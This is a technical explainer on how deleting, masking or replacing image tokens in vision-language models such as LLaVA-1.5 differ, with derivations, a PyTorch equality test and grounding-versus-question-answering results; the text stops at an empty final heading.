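# Deleting, masking or replacing image tokens in vision-language models: what each intervention tests

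## Image tokens, attention and three ways to take an image away

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Most widely used designs turn the image into hundreds or thousands of vectors, called image tokens, and feed them to a language model along with the vectors that represent words. Anyone with access to the model's internals can then remove parts of the image and see how the answer changes.

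Engineers remove image tokens to save computation, which for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, dropped half of the image tokens after the second layer of a 13-billion-parameter model without lowering its average score on a mixed set of tasks. Interpretability researchers remove tokens to learn which part of the image an answer depends on. For example, they take away the tokens that cover a dog, ask what animal is in the picture, and check whether the model answers wrongly. Either group can delete the tokens, block attention to them or overwrite them. Papers use words like "removing" and "ablating" for all three, but the operations are not interchangeable, because of how the model processes its input.

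### From pixels to 576 tokens

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is weak compared with the models of 2026, but few vision-language models have a simpler design.

The first part is a vision encoder, a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Inside the encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch, so each output vector can hold information from elsewhere in the image. A token at the dog's position may therefore hold information about more than the dog, and some information about the dog may be in tokens from the grass.

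The projector, a small network, then maps each vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, which used a single matrix for this, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a non-linear function between them. The projector changes the width of the tokens but not their number. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes as 576 × 1,024 before the projector and 576 × 5,120 after it, where 5,120 is the width for the 13-billion-parameter version.

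The language model is Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and the vision encoder has 24, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The language model's input always starts with a system prompt (standing text that tells the model how to behave), followed by the 576 image tokens and then the user's question. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. In the samples that Chen and colleagues collected, image tokens made up 64% of the input on average.

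The language model receives the patches as a single sequence, row after row, so the patch directly below another comes 24 places later. LLaVA-1.5 inserts no marker at the end of a row, so any information available to the language model about the picture's layout must come from the content of the tokens or their positions in the sequence.

### What a layer does with the sequence

Each token carries a vector through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

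$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ the output of a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The running sum $h_i$ is the residual stream. Since the feed-forward network never looks at a second token, attention is the only place where information moves from an image token to a word.

Attention works through three vectors that the model computes from each token's residual stream by learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ meets the key of token $j$ in a dot product, which gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights decide how much of each value token $i$ receives:

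$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_u e^{s_{iu}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A layer runs many such heads in parallel and combines their outputs $o_i$ into $a_i$. Token $i$ "reads" token $j$ when $\alpha_{ij}$ is above zero. The weights of one query sum to one, so removing some tokens from the sum raises the weights of the others (renormalisation). A query's attention mass on a group of tokens, such as all the image tokens, is the total weight it gives to that group.

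The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It is 0 when token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a later token gets no weight.

In LLaVA-1.5, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The system prompt comes before the image, so neither the picture nor any intervention on the image tokens can change the prompt's internal states. The question and answer come after the image and can attend to all of it, but the image tokens' states do not depend on the question. Patches near the bottom of the image can attend to those above them, but not the reverse. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) lists the remaining routes as image to question, image to answer, and question to answer. Image content can therefore reach the answer directly or through the question tokens.

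The causal mask also reduces the computation needed for generation. Because a new answer token cannot change the states of earlier tokens, the model computes their keys and values once at each layer and stores them in the KV cache, which it uses for each new token. If an experimenter deletes the image tokens from the cache after the model has processed the question, answer tokens can no longer attend to them. But the question tokens have already attended to the image tokens, so the question's cached keys and values still contain information from the image.

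### How the model encodes position

Only the mask in the attention formula depends on token order. Llama 2, and therefore Vicuna, adds position information through rotary position embedding (RoPE), introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position before the dot product.

The two-dimensional case contains the whole idea, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Let $R(\phi)$ be the matrix that rotates a vector by the angle $\phi$. The query at position $m$ turns by $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$. Their dot product is

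$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R(m\theta)^{\top} R(n\theta)\, k = q^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k.$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, $R(m\theta)^{\top} = R(-m\theta)$, and because the angles of successive rotations add. The result therefore depends on the positions $m$ and $n$ only through their difference.

A real head has more than two dimensions. RoPE splits them into $d/2$ pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, so that the score (leaving out the mask) becomes a sum over pairs:

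$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} \big(q^{(r)}\big)^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta_r\big)\, k^{(r)}, \qquad \theta_r = 10{,}000^{-2r/d}.$$

The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian, so a shift of one or two places strongly affects the fast pairs and barely affects the slow ones. RoPE does not rotate the values, so position affects what the attending token receives only by changing how much weight each token gets.

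For the same query and key content, the attention score between two tokens stays the same if both move 100 places down the sequence, but changes if only one of them moves. Deleting tokens from the middle of a sequence can change the score in this way.

It is hard to predict whether a change of distance will raise or lower the score, so it seems safest to assume only that it disturbs attention. Su and colleagues presented RoPE as weakening the link between tokens as they grow further apart, which implies that a shorter distance should mean more attention. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* They prove that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key whose weight peaks at that distance, and they show that for random queries and keys there is no decay with distance on average. They also found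 heads in the language model Gemma 7B that attend almost purely by position, for instance always to the previous token.

### Three interventions on six tokens

An example sequence contains one system token S, three image tokens I1, I2 and I3, and two question tokens Q1 and Q2, at positions 0 to 5. Suppose a researcher wants to take away I2.

| Intervention | Sequence afterwards | Positions | What remains of I2 |
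|---|---|---|---|
| None | S, I1, I2, I3, Q1, Q2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Everything |
| Re-indexed deletion | S, I1, I3, Q1, Q2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nothing |
| Kept-position deletion | S, I1, I3, Q1, Q2 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | A gap in the numbering |
| Attention masking | S, I1, I2, I3, Q1, Q2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Its slot, key and value, which chosen tokens cannot read |
| Replacement | S, I1, X, I3, Q1, Q2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Its slot and position, with other content |

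**Deletion** removes I2 from the sequence, leaving no slot, key or value for it. The remaining tokens can then be numbered in two ways. Re-indexed deletion numbers them consecutively, which brings I1 one step closer to Q1 and leaves the distance from I3 to Q1 unchanged. Kept-position deletion leaves every remaining token with its old number. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, point out that ordinary pruning code re-indexes. If the first two of five image tokens are deleted, the other three move to positions one to three. Researchers can also choose when to delete tokens. They can do it before the tokens enter the language model or, as Chen and colleagues did, at a layer inside it, after later tokens have already had a few layers to attend to them.

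**Attention masking**, or attention knockout, keeps I2 in place and adds minus infinity to chosen scores before the softmax, just as the causal mask does. Kaduri and colleagues write it as a second mask added to the causal one, equal to minus infinity wherever a token in a target set would read a token in a source set. The researcher picks both sets and the layers where the block applies. If Q1 and Q2 are the targets and I2 is the source, the question can no longer read I2 directly. But I3 can still read I2, and Q1 can read I3, so information from I2 can still reach the question. Blocking I3 as well as Q1 and Q2 from reading I2 is a stronger intervention than blocking only the question tokens, and "we masked the token" could describe either.

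**Replacement** overwrites the vector of I2 with another vector, X. The slot stays occupied, so the model computes a key and a value from X, and later tokens give the slot some attention weight and receive information from X. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used the average image token over 50,000 ImageNet pictures as X. Image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 typically have much larger norms than word tokens, and they chose the average to keep the replaced slot within the range that the language model normally receives. Their abstract describes the object tokens as "removed", although they were replaced. A related method, patching, takes X from the same slot in a run on a different image, usually one with a different correct answer.

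Deletion and masking both drop the term for I2 from the softmax sum of any query they affect. Replacement keeps the term but changes its size and its value.

Accuracy can fall after any of these interventions because the answer needed the lost visual content, or because the intervention changed something else the answer depended on. In *CAR*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) split the damage from deletion into one term for lost visual information and another for the drop in the image's share of attention. Chien and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy on one task just by restoring the original position numbers. Attributing the whole fall to lost content will therefore overestimate the importance of the tokens.

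### Grounding and question answering

Most of the measurements come from two kinds of task. In a grounding task, the model must locate something in the image, such as "the man in the red shirt", by writing the coordinates of a box around it. By convention, the box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. The standard dataset is RefCOCO, from *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016), with 142,209 descriptions of 50,000 objects in 19,994 photographs. People wrote the descriptions while playing a two-player game with no limits on wording, so phrases like "second man from the left" are common. Location words were banned for a sister set, RefCOCO+, but the model must still answer with coordinates, so it fails if it recognises the right man but misjudges where he is.

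In question answering, the model gives a fact about the picture, usually in a word or two. *GQA* (2019) is the usual example, with 22 million questions about 113,000 images. It generated the questions from scene graphs, which are structured records of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Some GQA questions concern spatial relations, but the answer is still a word, which a model can often guess from what such scenes usually contain. Neo and colleagues guarded against such guesses in their own object questions by keeping only images where LLaVA-1.5 named the object correctly, then failed once they had covered the object with pixel noise.

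LLaVA-1.5's training included both kinds of task. The 665,000 examples in its final training stage include about 48,000 from RefCOCO and 72,000 from GQA. Without any intervention, the 7-billion-parameter version scores 62.0% on GQA in tests by Liu and colleagues, and 56.14% on the RefCOCO validation set in tests by Chien and colleagues.

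## When masking and deletion are the same operation

In the six-token example, masking I2 has the same effect on the other five tokens as deleting it if none of them can attend to I2 in any layer or attention head and all of them keep their original position numbers. The model then computes the same states for those tokens and gives the same answer either way.

### Why the states match

Let $D$ be the set of removed tokens and $K$ the set of tokens that stay. Full masking sets $M_{ij} = -\infty$ whenever $i$ is in $K$ and $j$ is in $D$, in every layer and head, in addition to the causal mask. Under kept-position deletion, only the tokens in $K$ enter the language model. We can show layer by layer that $h_i^l$, the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, is the same under both interventions for every $i$ in $K$.

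Masking and deletion both happen after the vision encoder and projector have run, so each surviving token enters the language model's first layer with the same embedding in either case.

Now suppose the states match after layer $l-1$. A token's query, key and value depend only on its own state, and RoPE rotates the query and key by an angle that depends only on the token's position number. Both are the same in the two runs, so the score $s_{ij}$ is the same for any two surviving tokens. Under full masking, the attention weight is

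$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \in K} e^{s_{iu}} + \sum_{u \in D} e^{-\infty}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \in K} e^{s_{iu}}},$$

and the right-hand side is the weight under deletion. The removed tokens' values enter the output with weight zero, so the attention output $a_i^l$ matches. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so $f_i^l$ matches too, and therefore so does $h_i^l$.

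The same step applies at each later layer, so the states of the tokens in $K$ match through the last one. The model computes its scores for the next word (the logits) from the final state of the last token, which is in $K$, so the logits match too. Each generated token then joins $K$, and the argument still holds if the mask also applies to the new token's attention and the token has the same position number in both runs.

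Suppose Q1's exponentiated scores for S, I1, I2, I3 and itself are 4, 1, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 12. Masking I2 changes the 3 to 0, so the total falls to 9 and the weight on S rises from 4/12 to 4/9. Deleting I2 removes the 3 entirely, which also leaves a total of 9 and a weight of 4/9 on S.

In the masked run, what I2 attends to makes no difference, because no unmasked token uses its state, even though that state keeps changing from layer to layer. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, sequence length affects the unmasked tokens only through their position numbers, so keeping the full length does not otherwise make masking gentler than deletion. The masked slot only adds computation.

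Re-indexed deletion changes only the relative positions in this proof. If $r_{ij}$ removed tokens lay between a remaining token at original position $p_j$ and a later one at $p_i$, RoPE rotates by $(p_j - p_i + r_{ij})\theta$ instead of $(p_j - p_i)\theta$. Any difference between full masking and re-indexed deletion therefore comes from the changed positions. Deleting the whole image from LLaVA-1.5's input moves the question 576 positions closer to the system prompt but leaves the distances within the question unchanged. If nothing came before the image, all the remaining tokens would shift by the same amount and re-indexing would have no effect.

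On real hardware, masking and deletion match only approximately, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which can change with the length of the sequence. Blocking tokens with a very large negative score instead of minus infinity is rarely a problem. The widely used Transformers library does this in its simplest attention implementation, using the lowest number the data type can hold (Hugging Face, 2025). The softmax still turns that score into zero, provided the query has at least one token left to attend to.

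Masking and deletion can differ even when position numbers stay fixed if the model uses sliding-window attention. In certain layers of such a model, a token can attend to only a limited number of preceding slots, and the same code measures this window in slots, not position numbers. Deleting 500 image tokens can therefore bring the system prompt back inside the question's window, while masking them leaves it outside. LLaVA-1.5 has no such layers, but other models may, so the argument needs checking before it is applied to them.

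### How far a mask reaches

Masks in published experiments often block less attention than full masking does. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) stopped text tokens from attending to chosen image tokens but still let image tokens attend to one another. They kept the position numbers and token order unchanged, so any difference between their mask and deletion that keeps the original positions comes from the other image tokens, which can pass information from the blocked tokens to the text.

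Liu and colleagues contrast their mask with pruning, where neither text nor image tokens can attend to the removed tokens, and say that their mask preserves the image information. I think the contrast is right in principle but too sharp. LLaVA-1.5's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a blocked token's content can reach the text only through a later image token that the text can still attend to. The patch in the bottom right corner has no later image token, so blocking the text from it is the same as deleting it. The same is true of blocking the entire bottom half of the image, or all 576 tokens at once. The pruning method they cite, by Chen and colleagues, drops tokens only after the second layer, so it does not discard all of their content.

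This affects how to interpret their measurements. They ranked LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by the strongest attention link between each one and any text token, averaged over layers. Accuracy stayed stable when they blocked the text from reading the lowest-ranked 90%. Blocking the top 10% cut the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, by more than half. The drop is good evidence that the answers depended on reading those tokens directly, because it occurred with the indirect routes still open. The 90% result shows only that the text hardly needs to read those tokens directly. Deleting them might still do harm, because the remaining image tokens may have picked up some of their content.

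In another of their comparisons, blocking randomly chosen tokens left accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, at 55.7%, against 55.6% for the unmodified model. Perhaps the image tokens are highly redundant, or perhaps the unblocked routes still carried the information needed to answer. Deleting the same tokens while keeping the original positions of the remaining ones would help separate these explanations.

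A mask can also cover only some layers. Kaduri and colleagues apply each mask from a chosen layer onward. If the mask starts at layer 20, the remaining tokens keep any information they took from the masked tokens in the first 19 layers. Deleting the masked tokens just before layer 20 is still equivalent, because the proof works from any layer where the two runs have the same states. A mask on layers 10 to 15 alone has no equivalent deletion, because the other tokens can attend to the masked tokens again at layer 16.

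Some masks apply only once generation begins, so image information can still reach the answer through the question tokens. Masking only selected heads has a similar weakness, since the other heads can still carry that information. Kaduri and colleagues tried one setting that hides all image tokens from both question and answer, starting at the first layer. This setting meets every condition of the proof, so it is equivalent to kept-position deletion of the whole image.

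### Three moments to delete

The point at which researchers delete image tokens determines the scope of the equivalent mask. Deleting tokens before a given layer is the same as masking them in that layer and all later ones, if the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

| When the tokens go | Matching mask | What survives from earlier computation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the language model | All layers, all surviving tokens | Mixing between patches in the vision encoder |
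| After layer $l$ | Layers after $l$, all surviving tokens | The same, plus everything the survivors read in layers 1 to $l$ |
| From the KV cache, after the prompt | All layers, answer tokens only | The complete processing of the prompt |

Deletion before the language model is the most thorough of these, but it cannot undo the mixing in the encoder.

When a researcher deletes tokens at a middle layer, they remain in the early layers' KV caches during generation because each layer stores its own keys and values. Unless the researcher clears those entries, every answer token can read the deleted part of the image in layers 1 to $l$. The caches then also have different lengths. The Transformers code normally sizes the causal mask from one layer's cache, which works only if every layer holds the same number of tokens, so a programmer has to specify which layer to use.

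Deleting image entries from the cache leaves the most image information in place, because the question's entries still hold the information the question tokens already took from the image. Kaduri and colleagues used this to ask further questions about a picture from a compressed context one-twentieth of the full size, which kept 96% of the question-answering performance.

Cache deletion also comes too late to affect the first answer token. The model predicts that token from the state of the last prompt token, which it computed while the image tokens were still present. On a yes-or-no question the first token is usually the answer, so accuracy will not change, however much the model relied on the image. For the deletion to affect the first answer token, a researcher has to hold back at least the last prompt token and process it after the deletion.

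Deleting tokens from the cache can also cause numbering errors. In common implementations the model rotates keys before storing them, so the remaining keys keep their positions. But some code numbers each new token by counting the entries in the cache. If I1, I2 and I3 are deleted from the cache in the six-token example, the three remaining entries are S at position 0, Q1 at 4 and Q2 at 5. The first generated token should go to position 6, but the count puts it at position 3, before the question it should follow. The result is neither kept-position nor re-indexed deletion, and I would not try to interpret an accuracy score from it.

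### Traps in the software

A common mistake involves the two-dimensional attention mask, which has one row per input and one number per token. It normally hides padding, the filler that makes the inputs in a batch the same length, by giving real tokens a 1 and padding a 0. Setting I2's entry to 0 hides I2 from every surviving token in every layer, which looks like full masking.

In Transformers, however, the text generation function may also compute position numbers from this mask, by counting the ones up to each token and subtracting one. The mask 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 then gives the remaining tokens positions 0 to 4, so a researcher who meant to mask a token has run a re-indexed deletion. Calling a Llama-type model directly with the same mask produces the ordinary positions 0 to 5, which is full masking. A script that scores multiple-choice answers with direct calls and open questions with the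 generation function can therefore run two different experiments.

Masking can also change token positions in Qwen2-VL, an open model that gives image tokens separate row and column positions. Its code drops the tokens marked 0 in the attention mask before it numbers the rest, so masking the whole image moves the question to lower positions. Masking part of the image should cause an error, because the code still produces positions for the full grid of patches, which is more than the remaining tokens need.

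For finer control, a researcher can supply a four-dimensional mask, with an entry for every query-key pair. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends*, Transformers uses this mask as is instead of building its own, so it must also include the causal mask. If it only blocks image tokens, every token can also attend to later text tokens.

Whether the mask works also depends on which implementation computes the attention. PyTorch's built-in routine, `sdpa`, accepts a mask of either true/false entries or numbers to add to the scores. The `eager` option accepts only numbers. FlashAttention-2 and FlexAttention use their own mask formats and do not accept a four-dimensional mask.

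Researchers can also restrict attention by giving the Transformers library a function that it combines with the causal mask. Under FlashAttention this fails silently. The mask builder receives the function but never uses it, so the model runs with ordinary causal attention and the "knockout" removes nothing. Other attention implementations can also fail, in a different way, in models where image tokens can attend to each other in both directions. The code applies the researcher's restriction first and then adds the links between image tokens back in, so a block that should also have covered the surviving image tokens covers only the text.

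A mask of the right shape can still contain the wrong values. Someone used to padding masks may write 1 for "read" and 0 for "do not read" where the model expects 0 and minus infinity. The model can then read every token, including later ones, and the mask only raises the weight of the permitted tokens relative to the others by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

The developers of Transformers have made a related error. The code change *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* corrected how a numerical mask was converted to true/false values. Blocked entries held a very large negative number, which converts to "true", but in `sdpa`, "true" means that a token may be read. The conversion therefore inverted the causal mask. The person who fixed it suspected that nobody had tested that implementation thoroughly.

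Kept-position deletion can unintentionally block attention between the remaining tokens. To train efficiently, people often pack several short texts into one sequence and restart the position numbers for each. When the mask-building code receives position numbers but no mask and no cache, it checks for such packing and treats any step other than +1 as the start of a new text. Deleting I2 leaves positions 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, so the code stops I3, Q1 and Q2 from attending to S and I1. Passing a two-dimensional mask of all ones turns this check off.

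### A test of equality

The proof implies that masking and deletion should give identical logits, so a researcher can check an implementation of masking by comparing its logits with those from deletion. The check below assumes a Llama-type model such as LLaVA-1.5, run in 32-bit precision with the `sdpa` option.

```python
# x: input embeddings with the image vectors already in place,
#    shape (1, n, width)
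# gone: n true/false values, True for each removed image token
n = x.size(1)
keep = ~gone
pos = torch.arange(n, device=x.device).unsqueeze(0)

# causal mask, minus every link from a surviving query to a removed key
read = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool, device=x.device).tril()
read &= ~(keep.unsqueeze(1) & gone.unsqueeze(0))

with torch.no_grad():
    masked = model(inputs_embeds=x, position_ids=pos,
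                   attention_mask=read[None, None], use_cache=False)
    deleted = model(inputs_embeds=x[:, keep], position_ids=pos[:, keep],
                    attention_mask=torch.ones_like(pos[:, keep]),
                    use_cache=False)

gap = (masked.logits[:, keep] - deleted.logits).abs().max()
```

The deletion works on embeddings because some models stop if the number of image placeholders in the text differs from the number of image vectors. The mask still lets masked tokens attend to themselves and to earlier tokens. If it didn't, a row of attention scores could be all minus infinity, and its softmax would be NaN (not a number). The NaN would spread to the remaining tokens even where their attention weight on the masked token is zero, because zero times NaN is NaN.

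The gap between the masked and deleted runs should be about the size of ordinary rounding error. The largest difference between the logits from an `eager` run and an `sdpa` run of the unmodified input shows how large that error is. A much larger gap points to a fault in the masked or deleted run. If the masked logits equal those of the unmodified model, the software has not applied the mask. If changing the position numbers does not alter the deleted run's logits, the software has not used those numbers.

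The choice of tokens determines which errors the test can detect. The top half of the image is a good choice because tokens in the bottom half can attend to it, so a mask that blocks attention only from the text tokens will fail the test. The same faulty mask would pass if the test used the bottom half or the whole image. It also helps to run a re-indexed deletion of the top half, which should change the logits. If the logits don't change, the test cannot detect an error in the positions.

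Comparing logits on the prompt does not test generation, which also depends on the cache and the position numbers of new tokens. The comparison can be extended to generation by turning the cache on, feeding both runs the same answer token at position $n$, and comparing the logits again. The mask needs one more row and one more column so that the new token cannot read the removed tokens either.

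## How deletion changes rotary positions

Full masking and kept-position deletion give the same result because both leave every surviving token at its original position. Re-indexed deletion also shifts surviving tokens to new positions, and on grounding tasks this shift can hurt performance far more than the loss of the deleted tokens.

### Only distances across the gap change

Suppose a researcher deletes $k$ tokens and numbers the rest consecutively. Let $c(p)$ be the number of deleted tokens before position $p$. A surviving token at position $p$ moves down to $p - c(p)$, so the distance between two survivors at positions $p_j < p_i$ becomes

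$$\big(p_i - c(p_i)\big) - \big(p_j - c(p_j)\big) = (p_i - p_j) - r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = c(p_i) - c(p_j),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is again the number of deleted tokens between them. If there were none, the distance stays the same however far the two tokens have moved. When the deleted tokens form one unbroken block, two survivors on opposite sides of it come closer by exactly $k$ places, and no other distance changes.

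In LLaVA-1.5, the part of the image that the researcher deletes determines which distances between tokens shrink. Distances within the system prompt and within the question never change.

| Deleted, then re-indexed | Distances that shrink | Other distances that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | System prompt to question | None |
| Top rows | System prompt to remaining patches and to question | Between remaining patches; patches to question |
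| Bottom rows | Question to remaining patches and to system prompt | Between remaining patches; patches to system prompt |
| Patches scattered over the image | Nearly all distances to, from or across the image | Those between survivors with no deleted patch between them |

### The angles for a whole image

The attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 have 128 dimensions, which gives 64 pairs with $\theta_r = 10{,}000^{-2r/128}$ radians per position. Before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, each pair contributes $A_r \cos\varphi_r$ to the score, where $A_r$ is the product of the lengths of the query and key in that pair and $\varphi_r$ is the angle between them after rotation. If $k$ deleted tokens lay between the query and the key, re-indexing changes the contribution to

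$$A_r \cos(\varphi_r + k\theta_r).$$

The table gives the extra angle $k\theta_r$ for a single deleted token and for a whole image of 576.

| Pair | Radians per position | Extra angle, $k = 1$ | Extra angle, $k = 576$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ (fastest) | 1 | 1 | 576, or 4.23 after removing full turns |
| $r = 32$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.76 |
| $r = 36$ | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 3.24 |
| $r = 63$ (slowest) | 0.000115 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

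A larger rotation can produce a smaller change. Pair 32 turns by 5.76 radians, about half a radian short of a full circle, so it ends up about 30 degrees from where it started. Pair 36 turns less but ends up almost exactly opposite its starting point, which reverses the sign of its contribution. The 32 fastest pairs make at least one full turn, while the 15 slowest turn by less than half a radian.

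These angles alone can't predict accuracy, because heads differ in how much they use each pair. If a head's score comes mostly from the slowest pairs, a shift of 576 places will barely change it.

### Moving the question and squeezing the picture

The only positional effect of deleting the whole image and re-indexing is to move the question and answer 576 positions closer to the system prompt. The result looks like an ordinary text-only chat, where the question directly follows the system prompt. Kept-position deletion leaves the question at its usual distance from the system prompt, with no tokens in between. Both versions contain the same tokens, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the change in position. Pruning studies do not measure this effect because they always keep part of the image.

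Deleting part of the image can also distort the layout of what remains. If a researcher deletes every second patch in each row, re-indexing shortens each row from 24 positions to 12 and the image from 576 to 288. The top-left patch, originally 576 positions before the first question token, is now 288 positions before it. In the intact image, the patch at that distance is the first one in the thirteenth row, halfway down. Two neighbouring rows now share the 24 positions that one row used to fill, so by position alone the lower row looks like a continuation of the upper one to the right.

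If the model locates objects using the distances between patch positions, re-indexing after deletion should leave it able to recognise a dog but make it put the box in the wrong place. Pruning studies have found roughly this pattern. However, re-indexing in those studies also moved the question closer to the system prompt, so their results don't isolate the effect of the distorted layout. Deleting only the top rows would help to separate the two effects, because re-indexing would then bring the remaining patches and the question closer to the system prompt without changing the distances among the patches or between the patches and the question.

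### Grounding collapses and question answering doesn't

Chien and colleagues tested positions separately from content by keeping all of LLaVA's image tokens and changing only their position numbers, either permuting them among the tokens or shifting them. Either change alone lowered accuracy on RefCOCO but barely affected accuracy on GQA. Missing visual content cannot explain the RefCOCO drop, because the model still had every image token.

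They then deleted half of the tokens, keeping those that received the most attention from the vision encoder's summary token (CLS). LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set fell from 56.14% to 15.34%. Giving the remaining tokens their original positions, without retraining, raised it to 51.42%. On GQA, a question-answering benchmark, the corresponding scores were 61.93%, 60.43% and 61.44%, so testing only question answering would have shown almost no loss.

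Some published pruning methods don't preserve the original positions of the tokens they keep. Chien and colleagues tested PruMerge+, which keeps about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, and TRIM, which keeps about a fifth. On RefCOCO, PruMerge+ scored 3.56% and TRIM 3.15%. Restoring the original positions raised these scores to 28.70% and 17.90%, still well below the intact model's, as one would expect after removing so many image tokens.

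The size of the effect varies between models. LLaVA-1.6, a 13-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA-1.5 that also encodes the image at higher resolution, fell from 87.58% to 56.35% when half its image tokens were deleted and the rest re-indexed. Keeping the original positions raised the score to 75.50%. The re-indexed score was still higher than LLaVA-1.5's score with the whole image, so re-indexing does not always destroy grounding, though it did substantial harm in all five models that Chien and colleagues tested.

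#### Separating the shift from a change of order

The most dramatic result in their paper comes from MiniGPTv2, which has 256 image tokens. Pruning 1% of them (two or three tokens) cut its RefCOCO accuracy from 87.35% to 18.58%, while its GQA accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.77%. Re-indexing then shifts the remaining tokens by at most three positions, which seems too little to explain a fall of almost 70 points on RefCOCO.

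A more likely cause is that the pruning code also reorders the tokens. It ranks them by score and passes the top $k$ to the language model in that order, so the highest-scoring patch comes first wherever it was in the image. Even when 99% of the tokens are kept, almost all of them can end up at another patch's position. The MiniGPTv2 result is therefore good evidence that grounding needs the right positions, but it is a poor test of what closing a gap does.

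Deleting tokens at regular intervals is a cleaner test because the remaining tokens stay in their original order. Chien and colleagues tested this on three models. The third, Shikra, combines a CLIP encoder with Vicuna. The table shows accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set with half of the tokens deleted.

| Model | Whole image | Re-indexed | Original positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 56.14% | 7.83% | 47.08% |
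| MiniGPTv2 | 88.69% | 3.03% | 59.10% |
| Shikra | 87.65% | 7.83% | 80.13% |

In LLaVA-1.5, deleting half the image tokens while keeping the rest at their original positions lowered the score by about 9 points. Re-indexing the remaining tokens to close the gaps lowered it by another 39. Attributing the whole drop from re-indexed deletion to lost content would overstate that content's importance by a factor of five, and in Shikra by a factor of more than ten. Even the 9-point drop isn't purely due to lost content, because deletion also changes how attention is divided among the remaining tokens.

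Restoring the original position numbers corrects all the disturbed distances at once: those between patches, from patches to the question, and from both to the system prompt. We therefore can't tell from these results which of those distances grounding depends on.

#### How much position the tokens carry themselves

An image token's content could include its location, because the vision encoder has its own position information. Chien and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each patch's position from the encoder's states. Its accuracy was 98.37% at layer 1, 61.92% at layer 12, 7.30% at layer 17 and 2.61% at layer 23, which is the layer LLaVA passes to the language model. They conclude that the language model has to rely on its own position numbers.

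This seems broadly right, but the probe is a strict test because an answer one patch off counts as wrong. Its 2.61% accuracy is still about fifteen times the 0.17% expected from guessing among 576 positions. The tokens may encode location precisely enough to answer "is the cup on the left?" but not to place the edges of a box.

Question answering seems to depend little on the image tokens' position numbers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before they entered the language model, without removing any. Accuracy on GQA fell by 2.74 points, from 61.36% to 58.62%. It fell by 0.85 points on VQAv2, a general question-answering set, and by 0.2 on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. Even on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations, accuracy fell by only 0.33 points, though the model scored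 just 56.59% before shuffling.

Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that vision-language models treat an image largely as a "bag of tokens", in which order hardly matters. The grounding results show that this is too general, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the order of its image tokens when it has to write coordinates. Most question-answering benchmarks have little need for that order. Their explanation for the insensitivity, that image tokens have such large norms that they overwhelm the position signal in attention, is also doubtful. Llama-type models normalise each token's state before computing queries and keys, which removes most of the difference in scale.

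### What keeping the gaps can cost

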